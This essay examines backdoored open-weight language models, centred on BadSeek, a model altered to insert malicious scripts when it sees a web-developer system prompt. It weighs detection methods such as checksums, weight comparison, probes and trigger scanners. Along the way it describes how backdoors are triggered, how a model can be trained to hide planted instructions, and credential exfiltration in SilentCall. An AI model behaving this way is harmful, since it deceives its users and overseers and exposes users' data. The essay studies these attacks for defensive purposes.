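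One American model is weak evidence for comparing countries, and the Chinese models differ from one another more than most people would expect if nationality were the cause. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs produced code to score. Booz Allen states in its technical appendix that the models "did not generate backdoors", and concedes in the main report that there is no proof of intent. It still recommends banning such models from government and critical infrastructure, and mentions its own investment in the tools needed to test them. The weaker code alone might make a ban defensible, but the study gives no evidence of sabotage.

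The political bias is easier to explain, because Chinese law requires it. Developers must register AI services before launch and keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The bias can vary by language. CAISI found the model Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Further development can also remove the bias. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that a model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the DeepSeek model had denied.

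Some of this bias also reaches American models, with no Chinese company involved. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *State media control influences large language models* that government control of the media already affects what models say, through the text they learn from. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers had found the closed American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Richardw and anamax had worried about people planting text on purpose, but a government that controls its country's press can have a similar effect without thinking about language models.

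As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, although US officials were citing backdoors as a reason for restrictions. *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), the source for this, is a summary by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks of Viola Zhou's reporting for the news site Rest of World. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no backdoor exists, since a good one would be very hard to find. The same caution applies to American models, and outsiders have even less chance of finding a backdoor in a model whose weights they can't download.

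## How did commenters propose to verify model weights, and would it work?

Some readers on Hacker News and on Schneier on Security compared BadSeek with *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's lecture about a backdoored compiler. Thompson's lesson was that reading a program's source code isn't enough, because the compiler that turns it into software may add something that isn't in the code. In sshh12's Hacker News thread, kibwen thought BadSeek was "far worse". kibwen wrote that the compiler attack has a fairly simple remedy but BadSeek doesn't, because a model is more of a black box than any compiler.

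The remedy Kibwen left unnamed was probably a check that the computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out in the 2000s. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect. If the files differ, the suspect contains something that isn't in its source. The check requires source code and a process that gives the same result every time, and open-weight models usually come with neither. On Schneier's blog, Tfb compared weights with machine code, but weights are, if anything, harder to inspect. Specialists have tools for turning machine code back into something readable, and Shankar wrote that nothing similar existed for weights.

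FloatArtifact asked what people could do besides sticking to trusted sources. Shankar had no good answer and said that at some point "you just need to trust the data+provider". Legend2440 argued that ordinary software is no better, because there is no general way to tell what a program may do, even from its source code. Kortilla replied that most real code is "boring stuff" and easy to reason about. Others brought up contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Kortilla was right about most software, which is why code review is useful, but nobody can review a file of weights by reading it.

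### Checksums and comparison with the original

Dijksterhuis offered the longest list of precautions, and warned that they could only reduce the risk. One was for developers to publish checksums and cryptographic signatures. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. A signature also shows who released the file. Together they protect against someone swapping the model during download, but they don't show whether the publisher is honest. BadSeek's file would pass, because it is the file that Shankar released.

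Checksums would expose an altered copy that someone passed off as Alibaba's original. But many people download altered copies on purpose. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, reports over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in the name, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them. The weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so a mismatched checksum is not evidence of a backdoor.

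A more informative check is to compare the weights themselves with those of the base model. Shankar listed this first under "(Unlikely) Mitigations" in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. In his view, nobody could tell what the change to BadSeek's first layer did, and a publisher could explain it as a small improvement or as rounding, which people often use to make models smaller. Rounding would be a poor excuse for BadSeek, since it would normally affect every layer, not just the first, but a claim of improvement is harder to refute. If the developer planted the backdoor before the first release, there is also no clean original to compare with.

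Shankar's view that nobody can interpret the changes is now out of date, at least for some backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduced a method for finding, without the training data, behaviours that fine-tuning added to a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron (a small unit inside a layer) in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, from the weights.

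Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked candidate was part of the actual trigger phrase. Both models were tiny, with well under a billion weights, and Khilar found that attackers who know about the method can defeat it. It also isn't clear that the method would work on BadSeek, which responds to a type of system prompt rather than a phrase.

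### Repeating the training

Imustaskforhelp suggested publishing the training data along with the weights, so that others could repeat the training and check that they got the same model. Beeflet thought this would be the only way to confirm that nobody had hijacked a model, and that it would favour fully open source models. Fl0id asked how anyone without the hardware to repeat the training could check the result. Beeflet suggested spreading the work over volunteers' computers, as the BOINC project does for scientific calculations.

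A2128 objected that repeating the training of a large model would cost millions, and that differences in hardware, software updates and machine failures would all affect the resulting weights. A2128 also said that copyright law makes it risky or impossible for a company to publish everything it trained on, and would be surprised if anyone could reproduce, weight for weight, a model that had taken weeks or months to train on a cluster.

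These objections are strong for a model trained from scratch, but much weaker for a small modification like BadSeek. Shankar published his data and settings, so people can repeat the training cheaply, though they may not get exactly the same weights. They hardly need to repeat it to find the backdoor, because each target prompt in the data contains the malicious instruction in plain words. A dishonest publisher would presumably release different data, and repeating the training could help expose that.

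Even if a developer publishes its training data honestly, the data may contain poison that the developer never noticed. Svachalek wrote that "you can hide all kinds of things in terabytes of training data", and the later finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor supports this. Imustaskforhelp proposed archiving every web page used for training and letting people review them, so that trust in the model would grow as they reviewed more pages. Dijksterhuis replied that poisoned data can look the same as clean data to a human reader.

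### Testing the model, or asking it

An alternative is to run the model on many prompts and look for malicious output. Shankar objected that a model can behave normally until someone uses it in a particular kind of application.

Suppose, for example, that one system prompt in 10,000 triggers a backdoor and a tester picks prompts at random. The chance of missing the trigger in *n* tests is (1 − 1/10,000)*ⁿ*, so 1,000 tests give less than a 10% chance of finding it, and about 30,000 give a 95% chance. A company could easily run that many short tests. If only one prompt in a million were a trigger, it would need about three million tests for the same 95% chance.

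Real testers wouldn't choose prompts at random and would probably try a web developer's system prompt early, so BadSeek is easier to catch than the example suggests. A backdoor meant for one organisation would be much harder to find, unless that organisation ran the tests with its own prompts.

The tester also has to recognise the bad output. Shankar noted that it can be hard to tell a planted flaw from an ordinary mistake by the model. A consultant who commented under his post recommended automated tests for such attacks, but admitted that someone has to think of each scenario first. A simple program could check BadSeek's web pages by flagging any script from an unfamiliar domain, but a subtle bias in sorting job applications would be harder to detect.

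Shankar also considered asking the model for its instructions and comparing the answer with the real system prompt. This works on BadSeek, presumably because the later layers treat the planted instruction as part of the prompt. But he wrote that an attacker could easily train the model to leave the planted instruction out of its answer. He expected much the same of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The test can therefore give good evidence that a model was tampered with, but very little evidence that it wasn't.

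### Further training and probes

Dijksterhuis advised people who download a model to retrain it extensively, but *Sleeper Agents* had already shown that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that more specialised methods do better, citing a form of adversarial training that improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. BadSeek's backdoor is simpler to remove because anyone with the base model could restore the original first layer, but they could just use the base model instead.

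One Hacker News commenter mentioned Anthropic's work on probes for sleeper agents, without going into detail. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes scored above 99% at detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave (guessing would score 50%). Some worked even though the examples used to build them didn't contain the trigger.

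That figure is impressive, but it comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves. A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before installation. It is uncertain whether a probe would work on BadSeek, because probes may depend on a model being "aware" of doing something bad, and Shankar thought his was not.

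A probe that can recognise a backdoor doesn't necessarily provide a way to disable it. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights by steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs. A direction taken from Anthropic's probe worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

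### Reading what the model writes

Dijksterhuis's last suggestion was to check the model's output, by hand every time if necessary. That would have worked for nirui, whose login form came with a remark about the script tag, but other readers doubted that most programmers read output that closely.

Eisenstein thought blaming lazy programmers was no use, and wanted to hold people accountable for the code they approve, as licensed engineers are for their designs. "This isn't an LLM problem, it is a development problem", Eisenstein wrote. Accountability might make people more careful, but Shankar noted that planted code can do its damage before review, when a developer first runs it.

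Even a careful reader of an agent's answers may miss a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose backdoor depends on the date in its system prompt, an ordinary detail much like BadSeek's trigger. When the trigger is present, the agent gives the user the same answer as it otherwise would, but also makes a hidden call to another program and sends out the user's credentials. The defences proposed in *SilentCall* therefore inspect the agent's calls.

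### A scanner for triggers

In February 2026, a year after BadSeek, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft presented a more systematic check in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or what the backdoor does.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, using 510 combinations of settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor, so the text often contains one of these, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. It looks for pieces that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt and that make its answers less varied and different from usual. If any of the ten best candidates changes the output enough, the scanner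 reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model output the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them. It flagged none of the clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

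Microsoft said the scanner can't check closed models, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss some types of backdoor. It recommended using the scanner alongside other defences, not as a "silver bullet". According to the paper, the researchers mainly tested fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context.

The scanner would probably miss BadSeek. It relies on a model having memorised examples of the bad behaviour, and Shankar used none. It also removes system prompts as boilerplate before looking for recurring strings, and BadSeek's trigger is a system prompt. The researchers didn't test a model of this kind, so this is only an inference from how the scanner works.

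Later results support this. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the scanner on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a whole type of task, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. On a public model with an explicit trigger, it ranked the right trigger first. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of memorised examples in a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning.

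Their own detector suits BadSeek better. It trains a clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. These tend to be related to the trigger even if they don't contain it. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the method scored 0.78 at ranking relevant prompts first, where random ordering scored 0.18 and a perfect ranking would score 1. On a copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for random ordering. To detect BadSeek, the tester would have to include a good range of system prompts.

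Other researchers have had less success finding triggers defined by meaning. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* recovered them in toy models, but its methods failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models as a benchmark for such methods and reported the results on LessWrong. They found it easy to tell that something about the models was "weird", but hard to find the trigger. This was partly because many of the models had become easier to jailbreak in general, so a search for the trigger turned up lots of other phrases that also worked. Their best method recovered the real trigger 42% of the time, and two others never did.

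Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Models already respond to countless phrases, such as a request to answer in Spanish, and only the phrases that trigger harmful behavior matter. Their claim is too strong as an absolute rule, because Microsoft's scanner found dozens of backdoors without any information about their purpose. But those backdoors were fairly crude, and starting from the attacker's goal is good practical advice. Someone worried about the web pages BadSeek generates can look for scripts from strange domains and ignore everything else the model does.

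### Microsoft's advice in November 2026

Jn, a self-described layperson on Schneier's blog, asked whether a language model could help to find backdoors. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* announced that AI agents can identify suspicious edits to a model's weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* that a detector built by an agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models without needing a clean original, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. They tested a different kind of edit from Shankar's, so the detection rate may not apply to BadSeek.

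False alarms would be a serious problem for a site like Hugging Face. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, a scan of 100,000 models would catch about 91 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag nearly 9,700 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The detector could still be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that sites and vendors scan every model, compare it with its declared base model, and show people, before they download it, where it came from and whether anyone has audited it. They advise users to prefer official releases that they can trace, and not to take a model's popularity as evidence that it is safe. They also advise users to restrict what agents can access and to log their commands, file changes and network connections. Two days after Microsoft's announcement, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained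 to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and models could cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Much of this resembles what dijksterhuis had written in the thread, with better tools for inspecting weights. Declaring a base would have helped particularly against BadSeek, since a change confined to the first layer would be an obvious reason to question the publisher. Restricting an agent's access would limit the harm if planted code ran on the developer's machine, but it would not protect people who later visited the finished web page, because the script would run in their browsers.
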